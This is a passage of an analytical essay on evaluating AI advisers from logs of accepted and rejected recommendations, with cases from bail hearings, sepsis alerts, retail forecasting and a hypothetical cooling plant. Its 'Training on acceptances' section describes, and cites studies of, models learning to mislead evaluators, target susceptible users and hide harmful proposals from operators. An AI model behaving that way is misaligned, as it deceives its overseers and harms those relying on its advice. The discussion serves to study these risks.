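The researchers randomly assigned 1,011 online participants to four groups. In the rounds without the chef, one group saw no tip and another saw the algorithm's tip, "server should cook twice". A third saw "server should cook once", the tip that earlier players had most often chosen for their successors. The last group saw "sous-chef should plate twice", which a simpler algorithm had picked by counting differences between players' actions and the best strategy. The researchers didn't tell participants where the tips came from, so a general distrust of algorithms can't explain why players treated the tips differently.

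*Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri's follow-up to the experiment, reports that 24 to 48 percent of players followed the counterintuitive tip, depending on the round, while 83 to 88 percent followed the earlier players' tip. Yet 19 percent of those who saw the counterintuitive tip reached the best possible time in the final round, compared with less than 1 percent in every other group. The earlier players' tip was to have the server cook once, and players who saw no tip did this about as often as players who saw it. The tip's high adoption rate therefore mostly measured what people would have done anyway.

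Players' comments show how misleading their individual records could be. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, some players ignored the tip at first and turned to it only when they were having trouble. Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of the 247 players who had seen the counterintuitive tip. One of them had the server cook twice in the first round without the chef, took 41 steps and gave up on the tip. This player then had the server cook once in each remaining round and took 38 steps each time, so the tip would look harmful judging from these four rounds alone.

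Another player used the server more aggressively in general rather than trying to follow the tip exactly. Rounds like these can count as rejections even though the advice influenced them, so the rejected cases no longer represent usual practice. If the looser version of the advice helps, comparing followed and rejected rounds will understate the advice's benefit. When Lee and Sinchaisri ran the game with 60 new players, 65 percent agreed that they had at some point not adopted the tip because it was counterintuitive, and 57 percent said the same of bad outcomes when they tried it.

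Bastani and colleagues tested whether pushing people to comply would help, using another 1,496 participants who all saw the counterintuitive tip. Paying players to follow it in the first two rounds without the chef raised compliance in the final round by 18 percentage points, but players finished only 0.4 steps sooner on average. Combining payment with a message that high-performing peers had complied raised compliance by 13 percentage points and had practically no effect on speed.

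The averages are small partly because they include players who didn't change their behaviour. If only 18 in 100 players changed, a gain of 0.4 steps over the whole group would be about 2 steps for each of them, which is substantial given that players who saw this tip in the original experiment averaged 37.1 steps in the final round. But the combined treatment doesn't fit that calculation, so the estimates are probably too noisy to measure the effect of each extra act of compliance.

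Bastani and colleagues suspect that many players didn't know how to fit the tip into the rest of their plan. The original experiment supports this, because players who saw the tip to have the sous-chef plate twice did worse than players who saw no tip, even though plating twice is part of the best strategy. Ordering operators to follow a single counterintuitive recommendation can therefore also hide its merit if it helps only when other things change with it.

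The players were online workers earning bonuses of at most 75 cents a round, and the game had no randomness, equipment or danger. The researchers also knew that the counterintuitive tip was right. So the experiments are good evidence that people refuse correct advice when it looks wrong, but they don't measure how often advice that looks wrong is correct, or how often experienced operators are right to reject it.

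### Agreement with operators as a score

Developers often test an adviser on old data before anyone follows its advice, and a convenient test is to compare its recommendations with the settings operators chose. *AI Enabled Operator Assistant to Enhance Copper Throughput and Reduce Energy Consumption*, a 2026 paper by Kottana, Gondhi and colleagues from the automation company Schneider Electric, presents an assistant for plants that extract copper from an acidic solution. Its acidity recommendations were generally within 0.05 to 0.10 pH units of what the plants had used. The paper treats this match as a sign that the recommendations are realistic.

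The match offers some reassurance, since an adviser that proposed absurd settings would fail the test. But an adviser that copied the operators exactly would get a perfect score and change nothing. Any improvement requires departing from what operators do, and every departure lowers the score. At Bagdad, according to McKinsey, ore with more iron pyrite yields more copper at a higher pH than the standard recipe prescribed. An adviser that recommended the higher pH for such ore would have lost points, and it would have lost just as many if it had raised the pH for a bad reason.

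The Schneider Electric assistant's recommendations differed from the operators' choices mainly when laboratory results were late or iron levels were high. Operators may well need the most help at those times, but the model could also be least reliable then. The estimated 2 to 4 percent increase in copper throughput from the recommended settings comes from comparing the plant's measured results with predictions from the paper's own model. If the model is wrong about high-iron conditions, it will recommend the wrong settings and then predict that they work.

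### How caution and effort make bold advice look better

Selective adoption can also make a counterintuitive recommendation look better than it is. Suppose a recommendation gains 10 units in half of all situations and loses 20 in the other half. Operators can tell the two apart, perhaps because the bad half involves worn equipment, and they adopt the recommendation only in the good half. Every adopted case then shows a gain of 10 units, but following the recommendation every time would lose 5 units on average.

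Offering the advice still gains 5 units on average, as long as the operators keep choosing which recommendations to follow. Closing the loop would turn that gain into a loss, whereas at the invented cooling plant it would only have eliminated the adviser's saving.

Extra effort inflates the results differently. When people try something that worries them, they usually prepare for it and watch closely. At Bagdad, data scientists, engineers and metallurgists filled the control room on the morning of the speed-up, and the mine was already running at full capacity. Suppose the extra attention alone adds 8 units and the advice adds 2. The gain in the trial will be 10, but most of it will disappear once the new setting becomes routine and people go back to their other work. The error here is selection bias, because the extra effort would have improved results under usual practice too.

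Companies also choose where to try bold advice. McKinsey notes that Bagdad had stable operations, few equipment problems and a staff known for its willingness to try new things. These are good reasons to run a pilot there, and Freeport-McMoRan later extended the programme across its North and South American operations. But a less stable mill might handle a depleted stockpile less well. Consultancies also have little reason to publish cases where a bold recommendation stopped a mill.

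A log can look the same whether refusals have hidden a strategy's merit or caution has inflated it. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, operators adopted five counterintuitive ones and gained 10 units from each. If the other 95 would also have gained 10 units each, the whole strategy averages 1.9 units per recommendation. If the operators picked the only five safe occasions and the other 95 would have lost 20 units each, the whole strategy averages −0.95. The average for adopted recommendations is 1.06 in both cases.

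In the first case, the AI has discovered something the operators missed. In the second, it may be pursuing a mis-specified objective, or its model may be wrong about unfamiliar conditions. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require carrying out some of the refused recommendations, within safe limits, on occasions the operators had not picked. Measuring the five adopted cases more precisely would not help.

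## Are operators right when they reject advice, and what does their filtering conceal?

An operator who refuses a recommendation may know something the AI doesn't, such as that a pump has been making an odd noise, or may simply be doing what the shift has always done. The log looks the same in both cases, and because nobody tried the recommended setting, we can't tell from the log whether refusing it helped.

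Even decisions that look like plain mistakes can be hard to interpret. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, searched intensive care records for hazardous decisions in treating sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. One such decision was to give a patient with low blood pressure little or no fluid and none of the drugs that raise it. Clinicians did this in 54 percent of cases of low pressure. The untreated patients tended to be less ill in other respects, so the clinicians may have tolerated the low pressure on purpose, but they may also have overlooked it. Asking people for their reasons helps only somewhat, because they can also give reasons for habits, as with the minimum stockpile at the Bagdad mill.

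### How good are overrides?

Some of the most discouraging evidence comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases in a large American city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial. The judges overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and 54 percent of detention recommendations. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

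Detained defendants can't commit misconduct, so nobody knows what would have happened if the judge had released them as the algorithm advised. Depending on whether the missing outcomes take their best or worst possible values, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

The researchers narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases roughly at random within a given shift and period. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released many more of them than others. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. The value at that point estimates how often these defendants would commit misconduct if the algorithm released all of them. The researchers repeated this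 for many scores so that they could compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. That way, a judge who was merely stricter than the algorithm didn't count as mistaken.

About 90 percent of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although that estimate is rough. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The comparison with the algorithm doesn't depend much on the straight line. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

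The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. These better judges overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. Their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Years of experience didn't predict who did well, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. *Man and machine* (2026),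 a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the evidence on what set the better judges apart as only suggestive, because 62 judges is a small sample.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a result more favourable to human judgement. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendations of another risk-assessment tool in about 27 percent of 1,891 cases. Following the tool every time would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who would have stayed out of trouble. But the tool was harsher than the judge, and this comparison didn't hold the release rate fixed, so some of the judge's advantage may have come from leniency. Showing the judge the recommendations didn't significantly improve the decisions.

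Doctors did fairly well at catching bad advice in an experiment at a simulated intensive care unit in London. Each of 38 intensive care doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw doses presented as an AI's recommendations. The researchers had invented all the recommendations and made those for two of the six patients dangerously high or low. The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations if the AI were about to give the doses automatically. The figure rises to 92 percent if it includes cases where they asked for a senior or second opinion.

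The doctors also refused 29 percent of the safe recommendations. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, so most refusals were justified. If only 5 percent had been unsafe and the doctors had behaved the same way, about seven in eight of the recommendations they refused would have been safe. People can therefore be good at catching dangerous recommendations even if most of their refusals are unnecessary.

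The doctors' success rate probably doesn't carry over to subtler errors. The researchers made the unsafe doses extreme so that most clinicians would consider them inappropriate. The experiment couldn't test how doctors respond to a dose that looks dangerous but is actually better. The doctors looked longer at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't go back to the patient's charts and monitors significantly more, which suggests they were recognising bad doses rather than investigating them.

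Retailers can test overrides more directly by following the software in some stores and their own staff in others. Kesavan and Kushwaha did this at a car-parts retailer whose software recommended removing certain products from certain stores. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15 percent of stores and let its merchants decide in the rest. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* reports that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. For those products, the software presumably had less history to learn from.

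Human involvement helped in a later experiment by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could adjust the demand forecast that the software used. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports profits 4.92 percent higher on average than with automation alone. Nearly all of the net gain came from the fifth of products with the highest margins. But as with the judges, the frequency of overrides was a poor guide to their quality. Among established products, merchants adjusted the forecasts for about 82 percent of high-margin products and 79 percent of low-margin ones, though they raised profits only on the high-margin products.

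Useful knowledge doesn't guarantee a useful override. If $\varepsilon$ is the error in the software's forecast and $\eta$ is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the error after the adjustment is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon+\eta)=\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)+\operatorname{Var}(\eta)+2\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$$

Adjustments add their own noise, $\operatorname{Var}(\eta)$, so they reduce the total variance only if their covariance with the software's errors is below $-\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\eta)$. Kesavan and colleagues measured an added variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065, so the merchants reduced the variance by about 1,768. With a covariance of −1,000, the merchants would still have adjusted in the right direction on average, but the forecasts would have become less accurate.

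Forecast overrides seem to have a mixed record in general. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products. Downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped, while upward adjustments were more likely to do harm.

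None of these people were running a plant, and an experienced control-room operator may have better private information than a bail judge who reads a report and holds a five-minute hearing. But the evidence is too mixed for a manager to assume either that the refused advice was bad or that the operators were stubborn.

### How good operators hide a bad objective

Suppose a cooling plant's controller is rewarded for saving electricity but not penalized for equipment wear. Of every 1,000 proposals, 950 are sound and save $10 of electricity each. The other 50 each save $20 by stopping and restarting compressors more often, but cause $300 of wear. Operators carry out all the sound proposals and reject 45 of the 50 harmful ones.

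| | Advisory operation | Closed-loop operation |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals carried out | 955 | 1,000 |
| Harmful proposals carried out | 5 (0.5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Electricity saved | $9,600 | $10,500 |
| Cost of extra wear | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Net result | $8,100 gain | $4,500 loss |

The controller makes the same proposals in both columns. Its advisory record looks good because the operators are good at rejecting harmful proposals, and closed-loop operation removes that check. If they had caught 49 of the 50 harmful proposals, the advisory record would look even better, but closed-loop operation would be just as bad.

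Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help. If the operators stopped all 50 harmful proposals, an analyst who found no harm in 950 executed actions could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harm was below about 0.3 percent. That bound would be correct while operators screened the proposals, but the rate in closed-loop operation would still be 5 percent.

The operators' vigilance also matters before anyone closes the loop, because with these numbers the adviser is worth having only if operators stop at least 17 of the 50 harmful proposals. They may stop fewer as they get tired or come to trust the software, and each harmful proposal they miss will appear on the electricity meter as a small improvement.

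*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a theory of why such objectives seem reasonable at first. Designers choose a proxy that tracks their true goal well under ordinary behaviour but stops tracking it when software optimises the proxy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars behaved like human drivers. Software trained to maximise average speed made its cars block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still, and the true score, based on commute times, became about 25 times worse.

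They also prove a lower bound on how much a new strategy improves the true goal. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true goal under usual practice, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far the new strategy's situations and actions depart from the usual ones. With both gains measured in standard deviations under usual practice,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

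Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. The true goal must then improve by at least half a standard deviation if $\chi^2$ is 1, but could get worse by one standard deviation if $\chi^2$ is 9. The bound doesn't apply to a strategy that does things usual practice never does. Operators who refuse unfamiliar advice keep $\chi^2$ small, so a proxy gain while they are filtering is fairly reliable evidence of a true gain, but the same proxy gain in closed-loop operation may not guarantee any true gain.

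Operators may also miss harm that builds up slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained software to control a simulated diabetic patient's blood glucose with an objective that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. They show that a strategy can give only slightly less insulin than usual at each step and still take glucose far outside the healthy range. The doses in the sepsis experiment were extreme, but a clinician who approved these small reductions one at a time might never see one worth stopping.

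### Discovery or wrong objective?

Suppose the cooling plant's controller recommends restarting compressors in an unusual pattern, operators accept the advice a few times, and electricity use falls. The controller may have found a better way to run the plant, or it may be wearing out the compressors. Electricity use would fall in either case, so the saving shouldn't change anyone's view of which explanation is more likely, however large and precisely measured it is.

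To tell the explanations apart, the manager needs an outcome that would differ depending on which one is right, such as compressor wear or maintenance costs. The plant's owners should choose it before the trial, based on what they care about rather than what the controller maximises. Festor and colleagues faced a version of this problem with the AI Clinician, a sepsis dosing system whose original reward depended only on whether patients survived for 90 days. When they retrained it with penalties for hazardous decisions, it made fewer of them, but its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90. They caution that such estimates depend directly on the reward function, so the lower value doesn't mean that the safer version would be worse for patients.

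Judging operators by the AI's own objective is also unfair to them. In the cooling example, their 45 refusals cost the plant $900 in electricity and saved it $13,500 in wear. An analyst who looked only at electricity would count all 45 as mistakes and might recommend taking away the operators' discretion. Angelova and colleagues had stronger grounds for calling overrides mistaken because the law gave the judges a single, measurable aim. They still checked whether the judges cared more about serious offences than missed court dates. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before.

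Measuring wear would not be enough to expose the bad objective if the operators kept filtering. The five harmful actions they let through add an average of only $1.57 in wear per executed action, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in maintenance costs. Most of the evidence is in the 45 proposals they rejected, which engineers can at least inspect for a pattern. If most of those proposals involve restarting compressors, that is a good reason to check what the objective leaves out.

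### Training on acceptances

Developers want to improve an adviser by learning from operators' responses, and rejections do contain useful knowledge. If operators keep refusing to speed up one pump, a model trained on their decisions may learn not to recommend it, which is useful if the pump is worn. But the training signal is only whether the operator approved, so it is the same whether the operator knew the pump was worn or just disliked the idea.

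Training on acceptances pulls the advice towards what operators already believe, and it can also make a mis-specified objective harder to catch. Suppose the 45 harmful proposals that operators stopped involved abrupt changes, and the five that got through reached a similar result in small steps. If developers then retrain the controller to save electricity and get its proposals accepted, it could do both by using small steps for all 50 harmful proposals. If operators accept them all, the acceptance rate rises from 95.5 to 100 percent and the electricity saving from $9,600 to $10,500, but the plant goes from an $8,100 gain to a $4,500 loss. Training reinforces whatever operators accept, so this can happen without the controller intending to deceive them.

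The direct evidence for this mechanism comes from chatbots rather than industrial plants. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), which studies language models trained on user satisfaction, cites two results. Williams and colleagues found that models trained on user feedback learned to target the most susceptible users when those users' traits were visible. Wen and colleagues showed that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them. An industrial adviser with data on which shift was on duty could similarly learn to reserve its doubtful recommendations for the crew most likely to accept them. This would add another source of selection bias, because the kind of advice would depend on who received it.

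Some developers already limit how much they rely on approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta found users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward and relied mostly on comparisons by trained annotators. It used predicted thumbs-up reactions only to help select training examples. But the annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, which is still a form of approval.

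GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 percent higher acceptance rate for its code suggestions and a 20 percent increase in characters that programmers accepted and kept. The second measure is better because it excludes suggestions that programmers accept and soon delete. A plant could similarly check whether a recommended setting was still in place hours later. This would catch problems that operators notice quickly, but it would miss wear that shows up after a year.

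*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on a rater's approval, which target that approval, from rewards based on a separate check, which target whatever the check measures and are only as good as the check. Approval can still be informative if the rater has compared the answer with records or with the results of acting on it. For a plant, this suggests giving more weight to an operator's verdict after a maintenance inspection than to a click when the recommendation appears.

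Retraining also makes the old evidence about operators obsolete. Operators stopped 90 percent of the earlier version's harmful proposals, but training on acceptances tends to remove the ones they stopped. They could stop a much smaller share of the new version's harmful proposals.

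## Can statistical adjustment repair the comparison?

An analyst who has only a log can still try *adjustment*, which means comparing adopted recommendations with rejected ones that came up under the same recorded conditions. This works only if the log contains everything that influenced both the operator's decision and the outcome. People usually end up arguing about whether it does, as they did over a hospital alert for sepsis.

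### Three ways to adjust

Recall the plant with 600 calm and 400 disturbed hours, where useful advice seemed to add 6.7 units of energy per hour because operators followed it mostly in disturbed hours. If the log shows which hours were disturbed, the analyst can split the hours into two groups, or strata. Calm hours average 95 units with the advice and 100 without it, and disturbed hours average 115 and 120. The saving is 5 units in each stratum, and therefore 5 units overall. If $X$ stands for the recorded conditions, the general formula is

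$$\sum_x P(X=x)\,\big(E[Y\mid D=1,X=x]-E[Y\mid D=0,X=x]\big)$$

Strata soon become too small as the number of conditions grows. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 strata, more than the number of hours in this log. *Regression* avoids this problem by fitting an equation, here energy = 100 − 5$D$ + 20$X$, where $X$ is 1 in disturbed hours. It can handle many conditions at once, but the answer may be wrong if the equation has the wrong form.

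*Weighting* models the operators' decisions instead. It weights each hour by the inverse of the probability of the choice the operator made. Operators adopt advice in one calm hour out of five, so each of the 120 adopted calm hours gets a weight of 5, and together they count as 600. They adopt it in four disturbed hours out of five, so each of the 320 adopted disturbed hours gets a weight of 1.25, and together they count as 400. Weighted the same way, the rejected hours also count as 600 calm and 400 disturbed. The weighted averages are 103 units for adopted hours and 108 for rejected hours, which again gives a saving of 5.

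All three methods need some hours when operators adopted the recommendation and some when they rejected it, in each kind of situation. They also assume that, among hours with the same recorded conditions, adoption is as good as random.

Adjusting for an imperfectly recorded confounder can leave most of the bias. Suppose the plant's alarm detects only a random half of the disturbed hours, and the rest are logged as calm. Adjusting for the alarm reduces the apparent energy increase from 6.7 units to 2.9, so the advice still looks harmful, although it actually saves 5 units. An analyst who saw the estimate move a little might wrongly conclude that confounding was minor.

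The analyst should also use conditions from before the operator decided whether to follow the advice. Matching hours on the temperature after the operator changed the setting may remove part of the advice's effect from the comparison.

### The dispute over TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, scans hospital records and alerts clinicians to patients who may have sepsis. A 2022 study in *Nature Medicine*, led by Roy Adams, evaluated it at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before their first antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them. After adjustment for severity of illness and other factors, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among these patients than among the other 2,657.

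Promptly confirming an alert corresponds here to adopting a recommendation, so this is an adjusted comparison of accepted and rejected advice. Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, argued that the adjustment missed an important factor, the doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will probably both confirm the alert and treat the patient quickly, so the benefit of the doctor's suspicion is wrongly attributed to TREWS.

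To show how large this bias could be, they took emergency department records from two health systems and invented an alert. Starting at each patient's arrival, they flipped a virtual coin repeatedly and fired the alert at the first head. They looked for a lactate result, from a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Of the patients who already had a result above 1 mmol/L, they put a random 60 percent in the study group. Everyone else went into the control group, including patients with no lactate result.

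In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percent in the study group and 6.4 percent in the control group. In the second health system it was 3.6 and 5.1 percent. The imaginary alert can't have saved anyone, since the hospitals had already treated these patients. After Nemati and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, severity scores and the lactate level, the odds of death were still 2.21 times as high in the control group as in the study group in the first system, and 1.6 times as high in the second. The difference disappeared only when they adjusted for whether a lactate result existed at all, so the decision to order the test evidently carried information that the lactate level didn't.

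Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, replied that the experiment assumes its conclusion. They argued that it produces a bias only because its invented clinicians respond to the alert according to the lactate result, and that there was no evidence that real clinicians do this. They thought real clinicians would probably ignore alerts that came at random times.

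The reply also tested the objection on the TREWS data. To account for suspicion, it added variables for whether and when clinicians had ordered lactate tests, blood cultures or fluids in the 24 hours before the alert. To account for workload, it added the time of day and recent numbers of admissions and alerts. The mortality difference shrank to 2.73 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.06 to 4.52).

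### Who was right?

The coin-flip experiment shows that this kind of comparison can produce a difference about as large as the one reported for TREWS, even after a seemingly reasonable adjustment, but it doesn't show that the TREWS difference arose this way.

The lactate explanation in particular looks too weak to account for the 3.3-point difference in mortality in the TREWS data. Everyone in the first coin-flip study group had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L. Judging from the group sizes, about 16 percent of the control group did. In the TREWS data, clinicians had ordered a lactate test before the alert for 73.6 percent of the promptly confirmed patients and 64.6 percent of the others. If an 84-point imbalance produces a 3.1-point difference in mortality, a 9-point imbalance should produce a difference of about 0.3 points. The bias could be several times larger among TREWS patients, who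 were much more likely to die, but it probably wouldn't reach 3.3 points.

Workload doesn't seem to explain the result either. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* raises the possibility that late confirmations came from overwhelmed teams, whose patients might have done worse anyway. But when clinicians confirmed promptly, units were, if anything, admitting slightly more patients than usual. Admissions are only a rough measure of how busy a particular doctor is.

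The difference in blood cultures is more worrying. Clinicians had ordered them before the alert for 70.1 percent of the promptly confirmed patients and only 51.4 percent of the others, so the two groups differed considerably in prior suspicion of sepsis. Adams and colleagues adjusted for these orders but acknowledge that suspicion can't be measured directly. A doctor can be worried before ordering anything, or order a culture as a routine precaution. The added variables also don't identify the clinician, so they can't account for some doctors being both quicker to respond to alerts and better at treating sepsis.

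New test results can also arrive during the three-hour window after the alert and prompt a doctor both to confirm the alert and to start treatment. Variables measured before the alert can't account for these results. Adjusting for the results themselves could remove some of the alert's real benefit, because the alert may have prompted the tests.

The reply therefore makes a large bias less likely but does not rule it out. Even a perfect adjustment would not show how many lives TREWS saves, because all 6,877 patients had an alert and the study compared prompt responses with late or absent ones. Some doctors would have recognised sepsis just as quickly without the software. Nemati and colleagues also point out that false alarms might have distracted clinicians and delayed care for other patients. In the comparison, those delays would count as slow responses by clinicians, even though the software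 caused them.

According to Freethink, the researchers described their result only as an association. Later publicity has been less carefully worded. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeats a Johns Hopkins statement that the tool has already reduced deaths by nearly 20 percent in dozens of hospitals. That figure is close to the 18.7 percent relative difference in the 2022 study. In MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026), an executive at the hospital group MemorialCare cites a 3.6-point fall in mortality "when providers engage" with the alert. This appears to be the same kind of comparison.

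Both sides of the dispute had commercial interests. Suchi Saria, a co-author of the reply, founded and runs Bayesian Health, which sells the system. Bayesian Health (2026) announced in September that the tool had qualified for an additional Medicare payment. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded Healcisio, a startup from the University of California San Diego, which has its own sepsis system, COMPOSER. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes a COMPOSER study that found mortality was 1.9 points lower after two emergency departments switched the system on. That design avoids sorting patients by how their doctors responded, but has the same weakness as Google's before-and-after figures. These commercial interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments carefully, and most of the arguments can be checked against the published numbers.

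### Has anyone run a trial since?

No randomised trial of TREWS seems to have appeared by December 2026. The FDA cleared the system in April 2026, but the clinical evidence in its summary (FDA, 2026) covers how accurately TREWS detects sepsis, not whether patients survive. TREWS flagged 185 of 233 septic hospital visits (79.4 percent) within 24 hours of onset. That was below the target set in advance, but the FDA based its decision on the system's overall performance.

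Trials of other alerts show how hard it is to measure an effect on deaths, though they can't settle the question for TREWS because alerts differ in accuracy and in how staff use them. In the randomised trial *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, paging clinicians raised the share of patients who received the full recommended care from 17.1 to 22.7 percent. Mortality was 8.4 percent with the alerts and 8.3 percent without them. With roughly 700 patients in each group, the margin of error on the difference in mortality was about 3 points, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in dispute.

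Larger trials are feasible. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial* began in February 2026 with a planned enrolment of 150,000. It randomises the introduction of two other risk scores across hospital sites.

### Patients who took their placebo

Nobody knows the true effect in the TREWS dispute, so nobody can check whether the adjustment succeeded. The Coronary Drug Project, a heart-disease trial from the 1960s and 1970s, is a rare case where the answer is known. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* recounts the 1980 analysis that made the trial famous. Among men assigned to the drug clofibrate, 15.0 percent of those who took at least 80 percent of their pills died within five years, compared with 24.6 percent of those who took fewer. The figures were similar among men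 assigned to a placebo, at 15.1 and 28.2 percent, so the gap in the clofibrate group was not evidence that the drug worked.

Placebo pills presumably don't prevent death, so nearly all of that 13-point gap must be selection bias. Adjusting for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial barely reduced it. A later aspirin trial showed the same pattern. About 22 percent of participants who didn't take their pills reliably died, whether the pills were aspirin or placebo, compared with 5 to 6 percent of those who did. Many researchers concluded that no adjustment could make the two groups comparable.

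*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) challenges that conclusion. In their first reanalysis, in 2016, Murray and Hernán changed how they classified men who missed visits, updated the adjustment for starting characteristics and accounted for changes in the men's health during the trial. The gap fell from 10.9 points to 2.5 (confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0).

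Changes in health matter because a man may stop taking his pills when he becomes seriously ill. Adjusting for his condition at the start of the trial can't account for this, but the trial's doctors examined the men every four months. In their 2018 analysis, Murray and Hernán followed each man only while he kept to his initial level of pill-taking. To make up for the men who changed, they gave extra weight to men with similar health records who did not. The estimated gap was 9.6 points without adjustment, 1.5 after adjustment for starting characteristics and 0.01 after weighting.

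The last figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because its confidence interval runs from −12.2 to 13.2 points and includes the original gap. The 2016 analysis gives firmer evidence that adjustment removed most of the bias, although it did not account for the timing of deaths. The Coronary Drug Project, which had unusually rich records, supports the view that adjustment can work when researchers repeatedly measure what makes people stop following advice.

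The same weighting could help with slow changes at a plant, which operators may abandon when temperatures climb. The analyst could give extra weight to changes that operators continued despite a similar climb. But if operators always stop at a certain temperature, there are no such cases to weight.

### What a plant should log

The variables in the TREWS reply have fairly direct counterparts in a control room.

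| Possible confounder | Measured in the TREWS reply by | What a cooling plant could log before each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Existing suspicion of a problem | Earlier orders for tests and fluids | Settings changed and equipment inspected in the past hour |
| Workload | Recent admissions and alerts | Recent alarms, manual actions and number of staff present |
| Time of day | Three typical shifts | Shift, crew and operator |
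| Severity | Vital signs and laboratory results, from the original study | Temperatures, cooling load, weather and equipment condition, with recent trends |
| Unrecorded worry | No direct measure | Intended setting and level of concern, entered before the advice appears |

The data in the last row are the hardest to collect, because operators will soon tire of answering questions every hour. The software could prompt them in a random tenth of hours. If adjusting for their answers substantially changes the estimate for those hours, the analyst should distrust the estimate for the other hours.

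The log should also include the recommendation, how far it was from the current setting, and when it appeared. The analysis should include which values are missing too, as the lactate example shows. If operators request a water sample only when something seems wrong, the fact that they requested one may be more informative than its result.

### Checking the adjustment

An analyst can check for remaining bias by running the same adjusted comparison on an outcome that the advice could not have affected. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who took their medication more faithfully also had fewer road and workplace accidents. Heart medication is unlikely to prevent such accidents, so the faithful patients must have differed in other ways, perhaps by being more careful in general.

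An analyst can check for bias that remains after adjustment by comparing the plant's energy use in the hour before each recommendation appeared, provided that earlier advice didn't affect it. Suppose that, after adjustment, following a recommendation seems to reduce energy use by 4 units, but energy use was already 3 units lower in the hour before adopted recommendations than in the hour before comparable rejected ones. Most of the apparent reduction is then probably bias. If the analyst has already adjusted for the previous hour's energy use, the test needs another outcome, such as energy use in a neighbouring building that has no AI adviser.

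The suspected confounder must also affect the chosen outcome. Energy used for lighting could reveal differences in building occupancy, but it wouldn't reveal that operators reject advice when a compressor sounds worn. Passing one such test therefore provides only modest reassurance.

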